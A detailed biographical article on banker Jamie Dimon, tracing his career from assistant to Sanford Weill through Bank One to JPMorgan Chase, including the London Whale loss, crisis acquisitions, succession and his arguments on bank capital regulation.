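# Jamie Dimon: a career from Sanford Weill's assistant to chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, and how AI entered his annual letters

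## Tufts, Harvard and the years with Sanford Weill (to 1998)

Jamie Dimon, born in New York in 1956, is an American banker. He has been chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, since the end of 2005 and its chairman since the end of 2006. In 2025 the bank had revenue of $185.6 billion and net income of $57.0 billion.

JPMorgan Chase is both a commercial bank, which takes deposits and makes loans, and an investment bank, which raises money for companies, advises on mergers and trades securities. Banks get most of their funding from depositors and lenders. The rest is bank capital, which belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of loans, $90 of deposits and $10 of capital can lose $10 before any depositor's money is at risk.

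### Education and the first job

Dimon's grandfather and father were both stockbrokers at Shearson Hammill, a New York firm. Dimon studied economics and psychology at Tufts University, near Boston. In his second year, as McDonald recounts in the biography *Last Man Standing* (2009), he wrote a paper on the 1974 merger of Shearson Hammill with Hayden Stone, which the financier Sanford Weill was using to buy struggling brokerages. The paper examined how much money an efficient company could save by absorbing an inefficient one, the kind of acquisition on which Dimon and Weill later built their careers.

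Dimon's mother showed the paper to Weill, who asked if he could pass it around the firm. Dimon said yes and asked for a summer job. Weill put him on the budgeting team of the consumer business. When Weill boasted that every branch made money, Dimon told him that four of them did not.

Dimon got this opportunity through family connections. The Weills and the Dimons were friends who spent weekends together, and Dimon knew about the merger because his father worked at one of the two firms. According to a magazine profile of him at 35 (Worth, 1992), Dimon "began life with certain advantages" and was almost certain to get a Wall Street job if he could handle numbers.

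Dimon graduated from Tufts summa cum laude in 1978 and applied to about 15 companies. One made him an offer, a small Boston consulting firm that McDonald calls Management Advisory and Consulting and other accounts call the Management Analysis Center. After two years there he went to Harvard Business School. A classmate remembered that, weeks into the course, Dimon told a professor the figures on the board were wrong, then walked up and corrected them. He received his MBA in 1982 as a Baker Scholar, a distinction for the top 5 percent of the class.

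Dimon had job offers from Goldman Sachs, where he had spent a summer, and from Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers. He asked Weill for advice. Weill had sold his brokerage, by then called Shearson Loeb Rhoades, to American Express in 1981 for about $1 billion and now chaired the executive committee there. He proposed that Dimon become his assistant, at two-thirds of what Goldman would pay. Dimon accepted, and later told McDonald that he had wanted to help build a company, not be an investment banker. His father was still a broker at Shearson, so both now worked for American Express. The three other offers suggest that Dimon would have had a Wall Street career without Weill, though it would hardly have begun beside the top executives of American Express.

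Dimon's first large project with Weill involved long-term municipal bonds that American Express owned. Interest rates had risen steeply, so the bonds had lost market value and selling them meant reporting a loss. The company also needed new offices, and Weill and Dimon arranged for it to buy a tower from the developer Olympia & York instead of renting one. In exchange, the developer bought the company's old headquarters. The gain on the old building offset the loss on the bonds, and American Express moved the money into Treasury securities yielding 11.5 percent.

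In January 1983 Weill gave up running Shearson to become president of American Express, but found he had little authority there. McDonald quotes Weill's biographer Monica Langley, who called him "a president without portfolio" in *Tearing Down the Walls*. Weill took charge of Fireman's Fund, the company's troubled insurer, and resigned in 1985 after failing to buy it. Dimon, then 29, left with him.

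### Commercial Credit

Weill and Dimon spent the next year with a secretary in a rented Manhattan office, reading company accounts and looking for a business to run. Weill offered to become BankAmerica's chief executive, but the board turned him down. Two financial officers at Commercial Credit, a consumer lender in Baltimore, then read a *Fortune* article about his job search. According to *Sandy Weill* (Loomis, 1997), they went to see him without telling their boss and urged him to buy the company from its owner, the computer maker Control Data.

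Much of Commercial Credit's trouble came from its parent, Control Data. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Control Data had lost $255 million in a single quarter of 1985 and had called off a $300 million debt offering. A finance company borrows from investors and lends to households at a higher rate, so if investors lose faith in its owner, it can run short of money even if its loans are sound. Commercial Credit had also gone into businesses that lost money, including equipment leasing in Israel and loans to Latin America. It still had a profitable small-loan operation and a property insurer, Gulf Insurance.

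In November 1986 Control Data sold 82 percent of Commercial Credit to the public at $20.50 a share, and Commercial Credit issued new shares to raise money. Weill became chief executive and invested $7 million of his own money, a sum some accounts mistake for the price of the company. Dimon became chief financial officer at 30 and invested $425,000, which he called "a lot more money than I had".

Commercial Credit earned $46 million in 1986 on revenue of $1.1 billion. By Loomis's figures, small loans and Gulf accounted for about $25 million of core profit, which the new managers thought they could raise to $75 million fairly soon. Dimon moved to Baltimore for a time, and Weill and the rest of the team lived there during the week. They got rid of the Israeli leasing business and the Latin American loans and cut costs in the remaining businesses. According to Worth, the company sold $1 billion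 of assets over the following year, and its share price rose some 60 percent to $33. In September 1987 the company agreed to buy back Control Data's remaining 18.3 percent stake for $313.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). That price implied a value of about $1.7 billion for the whole company.

Total profit at Weill's company rose fiftyfold, from $46 million in 1986 to $2.3 billion in 1996. Earnings per share grew by 28 percent a year, or roughly twelvefold over the decade. Total profit grew faster largely because Weill paid for acquisitions with new shares, and earnings per share are the better guide to what an original shareholder gained.

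### From Primerica to Citicorp

Weill repeated the method used at Commercial Credit, buying an underperforming company, cutting its costs, letting the share price recover and then using the stock to buy something bigger. At Travelers Insurance, for instance, his managers cut the public relations staff from 28 to two. The most important purchases are listed below. Time gave the price of Shearson as $1.2 billion, while Financial History (2020) gave it as $1 billion plus a share of future profits. The Citicorp figure is the value CNN (1998) reported for each of the two merging companies on the day of the announcement.

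| Date | Company | Price | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Primerica | $1.5 billion | The brokerage Smith Barney; term life insurance |
| 1992–93 | Travelers Insurance | $4 billion | A large insurer, and the group's later name |
| 1993 | Shearson, from American Express | $1.2 billion | The brokerage Weill had built and sold |
| 1996 | Aetna's property and casualty business | $4 billion | More insurance |
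| 1997 | Salomon Inc. | $9 billion | Bond trading and investment banking |
| 1998 | Citicorp | About $70 billion | A global commercial bank |

Dimon's titles in documents of the time differ from those in encyclopedia accounts, which often list him as chief operating officer of Travelers and Smith Barney from 1990 to 1998. According to Worth, he was chief financial officer of Primerica and, from September 1991, its president. Primerica took the Travelers name only after the two companies completed their merger at the end of 1993, and The Travelers Inc.'s *Schedule 14A* (1994), a filing for its annual meeting, lists him as a director and executive officer. He took over Smith Barney in the mid-1990s while remaining president of the parent. After the Salomon purchase he was co-chief executive of the combined Salomon Smith Barney, and in May 1998 Weill and his Citicorp counterpart, John Reed,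 named him president of Citigroup, the company they were about to form.

That company could not legally last in the form they planned. The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks from firms that underwrite securities, which means buying new shares or bonds from a company and reselling them to investors. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 and its amendments kept the owners of banks out of most insurance. Travelers owned a securities firm and several insurers, so acquiring Citicorp would bring it under both laws. Regulators had already loosened the securities rule a good deal, so insurance was the harder problem.

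But the law gave a new owner of a bank two years, extendable to five, to dispose of whatever it could not keep. The Federal Reserve (1998) approved the merger that September on condition that the group make its activities comply with the law. Weill and Reed closed the deal on October 8, betting that Congress would change the law before the deadline. Otherwise, Citigroup would have had to give up its insurance businesses. Congress removed the barriers in November 1999 through the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act. Weill changed his mind in 2012, when he told CNBC that investment banking and deposit-taking should be split up again.

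### The dismissal

Dimon was forced out of Citigroup before the law changed. On Sunday, November 1, 1998, he was entertaining about a hundred potential recruits at his apartment when Weill and Reed asked him to drive to the office. Pringle (2025), in *When Jamie Dimon was fired from Citigroup, his daughters asked*, relays Dimon's memory of the meeting. Weill and Reed told him about two management changes, which he thought foolish, and then said they wanted him to resign. He agreed at once because he could see that "the board had voted, the press release was written".

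Dimon's departure was presented publicly as his own choice. CNNfn's *Citigroup's Dimon resigns* (1998) carried a company statement in which he said it was "a perfect time for me to leave". Loomis (1999), in *Citigroup*, a long reconstruction for Fortune, wrote that he had tendered a resignation, "but it was a firing". There are at least four explanations for his departure.

The best known concerns Weill's daughter, Jessica Bibliowicz, who ran Smith Barney's mutual funds. She wanted to head all of asset management and sit on the firm's executive committee. Dimon refused both requests, saying that she was not ready and that more senior people were not on the committee. She left in June 1997, and Loomis reports that Weill blamed Dimon. Time's *Dimon's Jewel* also links her exit to clashes with Dimon and reports that Weill was openly criticizing him by the following April. But Dimon lost his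 job more than a year after she left, and Reed, who had no part in the family quarrel and said he liked Dimon, agreed to the dismissal.

Paul Barrett, in The New York Times Book Review in 2009, gave another reason: Dimon had asked to be treated as an equal. Loomis's reporting suggests that this was a sore point. Weill had begun making large decisions without consulting Dimon, and then made him share the top job at Salomon Smith Barney with Deryck Maughan, the head of Salomon, an arrangement Dimon resented. In the Citicorp merger, Weill and Reed decided to be the only executives on the new board, which left out Dimon, a director of the old company since at least 1994. "I helped build Travelers," he protested to a friend. The title of president was little compensation, since only the chief financial officer was to report to him.

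A third explanation is the trading losses. A former colleague said in Euromoney's *Sandy Weill bounces back* that Weill had long taught his managers never to depend on traders for their earnings. Buying Salomon broke that rule. Salomon's traders bet on the gaps between the prices of related bonds. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, those gaps widened sharply, and Salomon Smith Barney lost $1.3 billion before tax on its own trading in one quarter. InvestmentNews' *The Citi Gritty* described Dimon as "taking the fall" for the loss. But Maughan, who came from Salomon and ran the firm jointly with Dimon, stayed on as a vice chairman, and an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Citigroup President Resigns* played down the losses as a cause.

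The quarrel over who ran the merged corporate and investment bank best accounts for the timing. Dimon, Maughan and Victor Menezes of Citicorp were its joint heads, reporting to the joint chief executives, Weill and Reed. "Five people in a room is a lot of people," Maughan told Loomis. The three heads asked for their number to be cut to one or two, but Weill and Reed would not choose, perhaps because neither Dimon nor Maughan would have worked for the other. In late October, 140 executives met at a resort in West Virginia and split into small groups to discuss the merger. Every group asked for something to be done about the management of the corporate and investment bank. Within about a week, Dimon had lost his job and Maughan had been moved to a new one.

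These explanations are largely compatible. The family quarrel and the slights had used up the goodwill that might have protected Dimon when the structure failed and somebody had to go. Weill and Reed gave a similar explanation a few weeks later, but they discussed only Dimon's manner and left out the history. Weill told Loomis that Dimon "needs to learn how to reach out to a broader range of people". Reed said that Dimon's behavior inside the company had ruled him out for the job, and that he might have used Dimon differently had he known more at the start. By McDonald's account, Weill later took some of the blame, concluding that he had perhaps given Dimon too much responsibility too early and so fed an ego that made it hard for Dimon to get along with others.

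Investors thought dismissing Dimon was a bad decision. Citigroup's market value fell by $11 billion, more than 11 percent, in two weeks, although it had recovered by the end of the month. Travelers Group's *Schedule 14A* from that March shows that Dimon had 2.3 million shares, not counting options. At the price on the morning after his dismissal, those shares were worth about $106 million. He was 42, and he did not run a company again until March 2000, when Bank One, a troubled Chicago bank, hired him.

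## Running Bank One and JPMorgan Chase, 2000 to 2026

### Bank One

Bank One was less than two years old when it hired Dimon. It was formed in 1998, when Banc One, an Ohio company with more than 1,300 branches in 12 states, merged with First Chicago NBD, which had itself been formed by a merger three years earlier. The combined company was the fourth-largest bank in the United States and the second-largest in credit cards. In *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders*, his letter for 2023, Dimon (2024) recalled that the bank issued three earnings warnings before the board looked outside for a chief executive. Much of the trouble was at First USA, the credit card business, which lost many customers after raising late fees and shortening the time they had to pay. Directors from the two old banks distrusted each other, and branches in different states ran on different computer systems.

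Dimon spent about $60 million of his own money on 2 million Bank One shares. In his first full quarter he took charges of $1.9 billion after tax, largely for bad loans and overvalued assets, and reported a loss of $1.27 billion. He halved the quarterly dividend to 21 cents a share, which kept almost $1 billion a year in the bank. He hired former colleagues from his years with Weill, including Charles Scharf as chief financial officer, and began moving the branches onto common systems. Bank One lost $511 million in 2000, then earned $2.6 billion in 2001 and $3.5 billion in 2003.

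Rakesh Khurana, then at Harvard Business School, opened *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002) with Dimon's hiring. Khurana argued that boards of troubled companies, under pressure from investors and the press, look for a charismatic outsider, pass over insiders who know the business and expect too much of one person. Bank One's recovery fits that argument poorly, though some of the recovery came from accounting. A new chief executive who recognizes the losses on every doubtful loan in the first year can blame his predecessor for them, and later profits look better as a result.

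In January 2004, Bank One agreed to a takeover worth about $51 a share, some 70 percent more than Dimon had paid for his stock. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen by about a quarter since he bought. Bank shares had held up better than the index, so Dimon cannot take credit for the whole difference. One success is also little evidence of how well boards choose in general. But the directors got more than charisma. Dimon had been cutting costs and repairing balance sheets since Commercial Credit, and Bank One needed both.

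### The merger with JPMorgan Chase

The buyer, J.P. Morgan Chase, combined four of the ten largest American banks of 1990. It was strong in investment banking and in lending to big companies, while Bank One had Midwestern branches and a large credit card business. The two companies closed the merger, worth about $58 billion in shares, on July 1, 2004. Dimon became president and chief operating officer under William Harrison, and they agreed that he would take over as chief executive in 2006. The board moved the date up to December 31, 2005, and also made him chairman a year later.

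Some JPMorgan shareholders sued in Delaware, alleging that Harrison had paid a premium to delay the handover. They said Dimon had offered to merge at Bank One's market price if he could become chief executive immediately, and that the two-year wait had cost them about $7 billion. The courts dismissed the case without a trial, so nobody established whether Dimon had made the offer.

Dimon managed the larger bank much as he had managed Bank One. The merger plan included 10,000 job cuts and $2.2 billion in annual savings. Within months of the merger closing, the bank canceled a $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of its technology and brought the work back in-house.

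### Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual

Dimon calls his financial policy the "fortress balance sheet," which means holding enough capital and ready cash to keep lending and buying through a crisis. The 2008 financial crisis was its first serious test. At the end of 2007, JPMorgan's tier 1 capital, the measure regulators watched most closely, was 8.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with 7.1 percent at Citigroup and 6.9 percent at Bank of America.

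Those gaps are too small to explain how differently the banks fared. JPMorgan's limited exposure to subprime mortgages mattered at least as much. It had cut back on these loans to borrowers with weak credit and had largely stayed out of the complex securities built from them. Citigroup had not, and it wrote down tens of billions of dollars.

Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest American investment bank, funded much of its business with short-term loans, many of them renewed daily. In the second week of March 2008, lenders stopped renewing them. On Sunday, March 16, JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm for $2 a share, or about $236 million. The shares had traded above $170 in early 2007. Bear's shareholders were furious, and they had some leverage because JPMorgan had guaranteed Bear's trades, and that guarantee could remain binding even if they rejected the deal. On March 24, JPMorgan raised its offer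 to $10 a share.

JPMorgan's fortress balance sheet made it a possible buyer of Bear Stearns, but it would not take all of Bear's assets, so the purchase also needed public money. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent about $29 billion to a new company that bought the mortgage securities and other holdings JPMorgan did not want. JPMorgan lent that company about $1 billion more and agreed to absorb the first losses up to that amount. Any further loss would have fallen on the Federal Reserve, which recovered its loan with interest in 2012.

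Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion of assets, failed on September 25, 2008, after depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days. Its failure remains the largest of any bank in American history. JPMorgan bought its banking business from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for $1.9 billion. The purchase brought $188 billion of deposits and more than 2,200 branches, many of them in California and Florida, where Chase had few. JPMorgan marked down the loans it acquired by about $31 billion and sold $11.5 billion of new shares to rebuild its capital. Few banks could have sold that much stock ten days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. In October the Treasury put $25 billion into JPMorgan as part of its program for the large banks. Dimon maintained that the bank had not needed the money, and it repaid the Treasury in June 2009.

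The two purchases later brought heavy legal costs. In November 2013 JPMorgan agreed to a $13 billion settlement with the Justice Department, other federal agencies and several states over mortgage securities sold before the crisis. About $9 billion was in cash, including a $2 billion civil penalty, and $4 billion was relief for homeowners and communities. The bank said that about 80 percent of the securities came from Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual. But the statement of facts that JPMorgan accepted also described its own employees putting loans into securities after reviewers had found that the loans broke the bank's guidelines. The bank did not admit to breaking the law. Legal expenses had already caused a $380 million loss in the third quarter of 2013, its first under Dimon.

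By October 2012, before that settlement, Dimon estimated that Bear Stearns had cost the bank between $5 billion and $10 billion. In his letter for 2014, published in April 2015, he told shareholders that he would not do such a deal again and doubted that the board would let him take such a call. He had expected the government to be more lenient with a buyer it had encouraged. He did not say the same of the Washington Mutual deal, which gave Chase the branches for a national consumer business.

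### The London Whale

JPMorgan's next large loss was entirely of its own making. Its chief investment office invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion. The office's London traders also ran a portfolio of credit default swaps, which work like insurance on debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a borrower defaults. The traders mostly used indexes that each covered a hundred or so companies. The portfolio had begun as protection against a wave of defaults, which would have hurt the rest of the bank.

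According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), managers told the traders late in 2011 to reduce the portfolio's risk because new rules would require more capital against it. Selling the positions would have cost around $500 million. The traders instead offset the protection they had bought on weaker companies by selling protection on stronger ones, and the fees from the sales helped pay for the purchases. In three months the net amount of debt the contracts covered grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

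The two sides did not offset each other as the traders had planned, and losses mounted. The positions were so large that the traders could not close them without moving prices against themselves. Hedge funds noticed the positions and bet against them. One trader, Bruno Iksil, became known in the market as the London Whale.

Value at risk, the bank's estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty, should have been its main warning. It did give a warning in January 2012, when the investment office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model, and its value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The positions had not changed, but the traders were back under the limit and could add to them.

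The new model ran on spreadsheets into which an employee copied data by hand. Treasury & Risk (2013) and Dear Analyst, a podcast about spreadsheets, both highlighted a formula error, described in the appendix to the bank's review, that lowered the model's result. The spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the apparent volatility. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8 percent instead of about 9.5 percent. The model had other flaws, and managers had ignored other warnings. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits in the first four months of 2012.

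Ina Drew, who ran the investment office, ordered the traders to stop in late March. Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal reported on the giant positions about two weeks later. On April 13 Dimon told analysts the matter was "a complete tempest in a teapot". He had relied on assurances from Drew and others, but the subcommittee found that senior executives already had information about the size of the positions and the losses. On May 10 he announced a loss of about $2 billion and called the strategy "flawed, complex, poorly reviewed, poorly executed and poorly monitored". The bank also went back to the old risk model, which put the office's average value at risk for the first quarter at $129 million, compared with the $67 million it had reported in April.

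The final loss was $6.2 billion. Part of it had stayed hidden because the traders valued their positions too favorably, and in July the bank reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million to correct this.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Dimon's fault. The bank's task force, led by an executive who reported to him, concluded in January 2013 that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, thought this far too gentle and noted that the task force had described its views on Dimon as consistent with Dimon's own. A committee of outside directors, with its own lawyers, agreed with the substance of the task force's review. The Senate subcommittee was harsher about the bank's dealings with the public and its regulators, and its account of the April call is more damaging to Dimon. Nobody showed that he knew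 the true size of the loss that day, but he publicly dismissed a problem he had not yet examined.

The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, from $23 million the year before, taking the whole reduction from his bonus, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). The directors also postponed for up to 18 months his right to exercise 2 million options granted in 2008. They held him ultimately responsible for the failures but gave him credit for his response. They also noted that the bank had still earned a record $21.3 billion that year, so the loss, though large, did not come close to threatening the bank. In May 2013 about a third of shareholder votes favored removing him as chairman. That autumn the bank admitted breaking securities law and paid $920 million to American and British regulators, then another $100 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The board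 raised Dimon's pay to $20 million for 2013.

### First Republic and the Epstein lawsuits

First Republic, a San Francisco bank, had made large mortgages to wealthy customers at low fixed rates. When interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, those loans lost value, and most of the bank's deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, customers withdrew about $100 billion from First Republic within weeks. Dimon helped persuade 11 large banks to deposit $30 billion there, but that only delayed the bank's failure. Regulators seized it on May 1 and sold most of it to JPMorgan the same day.

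JPMorgan paid the FDIC $10.6 billion and took over about $173 billion of loans and $92 billion of deposits. The FDIC agreed to share losses on many of the loans and lent JPMorgan $50 billion. American law generally bars a bank with more than 10 percent of the country's deposits from buying another, but makes an exception for failing banks. JPMorgan was over the limit, so buying a failing bank was one of the few ways it could still acquire another American bank.

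In the letter for 2023, Dimon wrote that the purchase gave "a new, secure home to over half a million First Republic customers". JPMorgan also booked a gain of $3 billion, and its forecast of the extra yearly earnings rose from $500 million to nearly $2 billion. Dimon argued that these figures overstated the deal's benefit. About a third of the extra earnings came from using spare capital and cash, which the bank could have done without First Republic, and some 7,600 employees had turned from other projects to work on the integration. Both points are fair, but two-thirds of nearly $2 billion is still well above the original forecast. After Bear Stearns, Dimon had reason to be careful about the terms, and the FDIC carried much of the risk in the First Republic purchase.

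That summer JPMorgan also settled lawsuits over Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who was its client from 1998 to 2013. Epstein had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. Women he had abused sued the bank, alleging that it had ignored warnings from its staff and profited from his business. The US Virgin Islands, where he had a home, filed a similar suit. JPMorgan agreed to pay $290 million to the victims in June 2023 and $75 million in the Virgin Islands case in September.

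The bank did not admit liability. It said it regretted any association with Epstein and would not have kept him as a client had it believed he was using the bank to commit his crimes. It blamed Jes Staley, a former senior executive who had been close to Epstein, and sued him, then settled that case too. Dimon testified that he did not recall knowing anything about Epstein until the news reports of 2019. Because the cases were settled, no jury weighed that testimony. If it is accurate, the bank kept a client with a notorious conviction for five years, and the question of whether to keep him never reached its chief executive.

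### Pay, returns and succession

Shareholders have rarely challenged Dimon's pay. The main exception was in 2022, when only 31 percent of votes supported the bank's executive pay after the board gave him options valued at about $52 million to stay several more years. The vote was advisory and he kept the options, but the board promised not to give him another special award. His regular pay for 2024 was $39 million.

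The case for Dimon's high pay rests on the bank's long-run returns. In his *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* for 2025, published in April 2026, Dimon reported that JPMorgan's shares had beaten both the S&P 500 and S&P's index of financial companies over ten years and since the 2004 merger. Excluding dividends, the shares rose from about $38 at the merger to about $320 at the end of 2025, a little over eightfold, while the S&P 500 rose about sixfold.

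JPMorgan's lead came late, and at the end of 2011, seven years after the merger and following a financial crisis, its shares stood at about $33, less than at the time of the merger. The financial index was also easy to beat over this period because it once included several companies that collapsed in 2008. The S&P 500 is a better benchmark, and JPMorgan's shares have beaten it since 2004 by somewhat under two percentage points a year before dividends, which compounds to a large difference over two decades.

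Dimon has stayed so long that several possible successors have left to run other companies. Scharf now heads Wells Fargo, and Bill Winters, a former head of the investment bank, runs Standard Chartered. Daniel Pinto was one of two executives who stood in for Dimon when he had emergency heart surgery in 2020. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that the board had named Pinto as the person who could step in at short notice. But JPMorgan Chase announced in January 2025 that Pinto would retire at the end of 2026, and he gave up the presidency in June 2025.

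On June 25, 2026, the board made its clearest move on succession when JPMorgan Chase named Doug Petno and Troy Rohrbaugh co-presidents and gave each one of its two largest businesses (JPMorgan Chase, 2026). Petno, who made his career advising corporate clients, now runs the commercial and investment bank alone. Rohrbaugh, a former currency derivatives trader, took over consumer banking from Marianne Lake. Lake, long seen as a front-runner to succeed Dimon, is retiring at the end of the year. Rohrbaugh's new role looks meant to prepare him for the top job, since consumer banking was where he had the least experience.

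Reporters disagreed about whether anyone besides the two co-presidents was still in contention to succeed Dimon. Sweet (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase promotes Petno, Rohrbaugh to copresidents, setting up two more successors*, still counted Jennifer Piepszak, the chief operating officer, and Mary Erdoes, who runs asset management. Piepszak had withdrawn about a year and a half earlier, and Fortune (2026) described a race between two men. Fox Business' *JPMorgan names 2 new co-presidents, setting up race to succeed Jamie Dimon* (2026) reported that Erdoes was out as well. The retention awards fit the narrower list, with $20 million each for Piepszak and Erdoes and, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan names co-presidents as Lake quits and Dimon succession edges closer* (2026), $30 million for the co-presidents.

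For years, when asked about retirement, Dimon usually said it was five years away. In May 2024 he told investors that this was no longer true, but he gave no date. As of December 2026 he is 70 and still chairman and chief executive. The board has not named a successor, and Dimon says the timing of his departure is up to the directors.

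## Dimon as a spokesman for the banking industry

Dimon's standing outside JPMorgan dates largely from 2008. His bank stayed profitable in every quarter of the financial crisis, and most of its large rivals changed chief executives in the years that followed. Since Lloyd Blankfein left Goldman Sachs in 2018, Dimon has been the only head of a big Wall Street bank who also held the job during the crisis.

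From 2007 to 2012 Dimon also sat on the nine-member board of a regulator, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as one of three directors who represented commercial banks. Those directors do not supervise banks, but his position looked awkward when the reserve bank financed JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns, and more so in 2012, when Elizabeth Warren, then running for the Senate, called on him to resign after the London Whale loss.

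### The letter and the lobbying

Dimon's best-known means of persuasion is his annual letter to shareholders. Such letters have no required length and few required subjects, and his letter for 2016, published in April 2017, ran to 17,349 words. Henry, in *JPMorgan's Dimon, in Shareholder Letter, Calls for Regulatory Changes*, reported that a third of it argued for new rules on bank capital, liquidity and mortgages. Few shareholders can influence such rules, so Dimon was presumably also writing for legislators, regulators and journalists. Henry attributed the letters' wide readership to the bank's profits and its performance in the crisis.

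In his letter for 2025, Dimon wrote that writing it "makes us analyze and answer complex questions". The letter also lets him argue at length without interruption. Testifying before Congress is less comfortable, though senators were gentle with him in June 2012, when he testified about the London Whale and several asked his advice on regulation. In December 2023, he and the chief executives of seven other banks appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to oppose a large increase in capital requirements.

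Most of the lobbying happens in private. Dimon counted 396 trips to Washington over ten years, or about one every nine days, with some 300 visits to regulators, administration officials and members of Congress. The total appears to include trips by his colleagues. Small banks have to leave most of this work to their trade associations.

From 2017 to 2019 Dimon also chaired the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives that lobbies for large American companies. In August 2019, 181 of its members signed a statement on the purpose of a corporation, promising to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Since 1997 the Roundtable had held that a company exists mainly for its shareholders.

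The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, objected that making managers accountable to everyone would leave them accountable to no one. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School later asked the companies whether their boards had approved the statement. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said no, which suggests that few chief executives expected it to change much. Dimon's own view makes the change smaller still, because he holds that a company can build shareholder value only by looking after its customers, employees and communities. That may often be true, but it gives a board no guidance when those interests conflict.

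### The argument on regulation

At a bankers' conference in June 2011, Dimon asked Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, whether anyone had studied the combined effect of all the new banking rules. Bernanke conceded that nobody really had. Dimon has made the same complaint ever since, and his annual letter for 2025 contains the fullest version of his argument.

Dimon concedes that the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed "accomplished some good things". But he argues that several agencies write rules for the same banks, that no single agency can change the whole, and that the requirements swing with each change of leadership. Recent proposals support his last point, though his own lobbying was one cause of the swings. In 2023 regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19 percent, in 2024 they cut the planned increase to 9 percent,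 and in March 2026 they proposed a reduction.

He also argues that the rules measure risk badly. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a Treasury bond, and then interest rates rise and the bond's market price falls to $80. If the bank has declared that it will hold the bond to maturity, it doesn't have to subtract the $20 loss from its regulatory capital. But if depositors then withdraw their money, the bank has to sell the bond for $80. Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of such losses at the end of 2022, almost as much as its entire equity. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which estimates how much banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, had not prepared regulators for a rapid rise in rates.

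This is good evidence that the rule was badly designed, but the problem, as Dimon accepts, was that it was too lenient. He would limit holdings of these securities, cap banks' exposure to interest rates and force banks whose capital falls below set levels to cut dividends or raise money. He would also have banks keep enough cash available to repay more than half of the uninsured deposits most likely to be withdrawn. In exchange, he wants regulators to count assets that a bank could pledge to the Federal Reserve for a loan, which would add almost $500 billion to JPMorgan's lendable funds.

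The last step in the argument is that high capital requirements drive lending out of banks and into private funds and other firms that face looser rules. In a 2018 study of the American mortgage market, Greg Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60 percent of the growth of nonbank lenders to regulation and about 30 percent to technology. The effect is real, but whether it is bad depends on who bears the losses. A private fund whose investors cannot withdraw at short notice may be a safer holder of a risky loan than a bank with insured deposits, unless the fund has borrowed heavily from banks.

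Regulators have moved some way toward Dimon's position. In the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026), its chair said that parts of the post-crisis regime "may warrant recalibration". Dimon had complained in his letter for 2016 that banks did not fully understand the models behind the stress test. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Federal Reserve will now ask for comment on its models and scenarios every year and average the results over two years. The changes cannot be credited to Dimon alone, since banking associations had sued over the test in 2024.

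### The GSIB surcharge

Dimon's longest quarrel is over the GSIB surcharge, the extra capital that regulators require of banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system. The surcharge began as part of Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis. In September 2011, at a private meeting in Washington, Dimon told Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada and later Canada's prime minister, that provisions of the agreement were "anti-American". Days later Carney said publicly that banks feeling the pressure had done too little for too long.

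Dimon had a point about some details, such as liquidity rules that favored a type of mortgage bond common in Europe. But the American authorities were stricter than the international ones on the surcharge. JPMorgan's surcharge is 2.5 percent under the Basel formula. It would be about 5.0 percent under the second formula that the Federal Reserve added in 2015, even after the changes proposed in 2026. Dimon called that level "un-American" in his letter for 2025.

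If an ordinary large bank must fund 10 percent of a $100 loan that regulators count at full value with capital, it needs $10 from its shareholders. JPMorgan, whose requirement is 5 points higher, needs $15 for the same loan, or 50 percent more. If shareholders expect a return of 12 percent and the bank can borrow at 4 percent, the extra $5 costs JPMorgan 40 cents a year before tax. It would have to charge 0.4 percentage points more interest to recover that, or accept a lower return.

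Regulators reply that the lenders differ, even if the loan is the same. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that the surcharge makes a giant bank less likely to fail, which reduces the danger to the whole system. If one bank's collapse would do five times as much damage as another's, its chance of collapsing must be one-fifth as high for the expected damage to be equal.

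Economists add that shareholders have their own reasons to prefer that a bank have less capital. If the $100 loan earns $1.50, the return is 15 percent on $10 of capital but only 10 percent on $15. If the loan loses $12, shareholders with $10 at stake lose all of it and somebody else bears the other $2, while shareholders with $15 at stake bear the whole loss. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), also argued that bankers exaggerate the cost of capital, because a bank with more of it is safer and its shareholders should accept a lower return. By that reasoning, the true cost in the example would be less than 40 cents.

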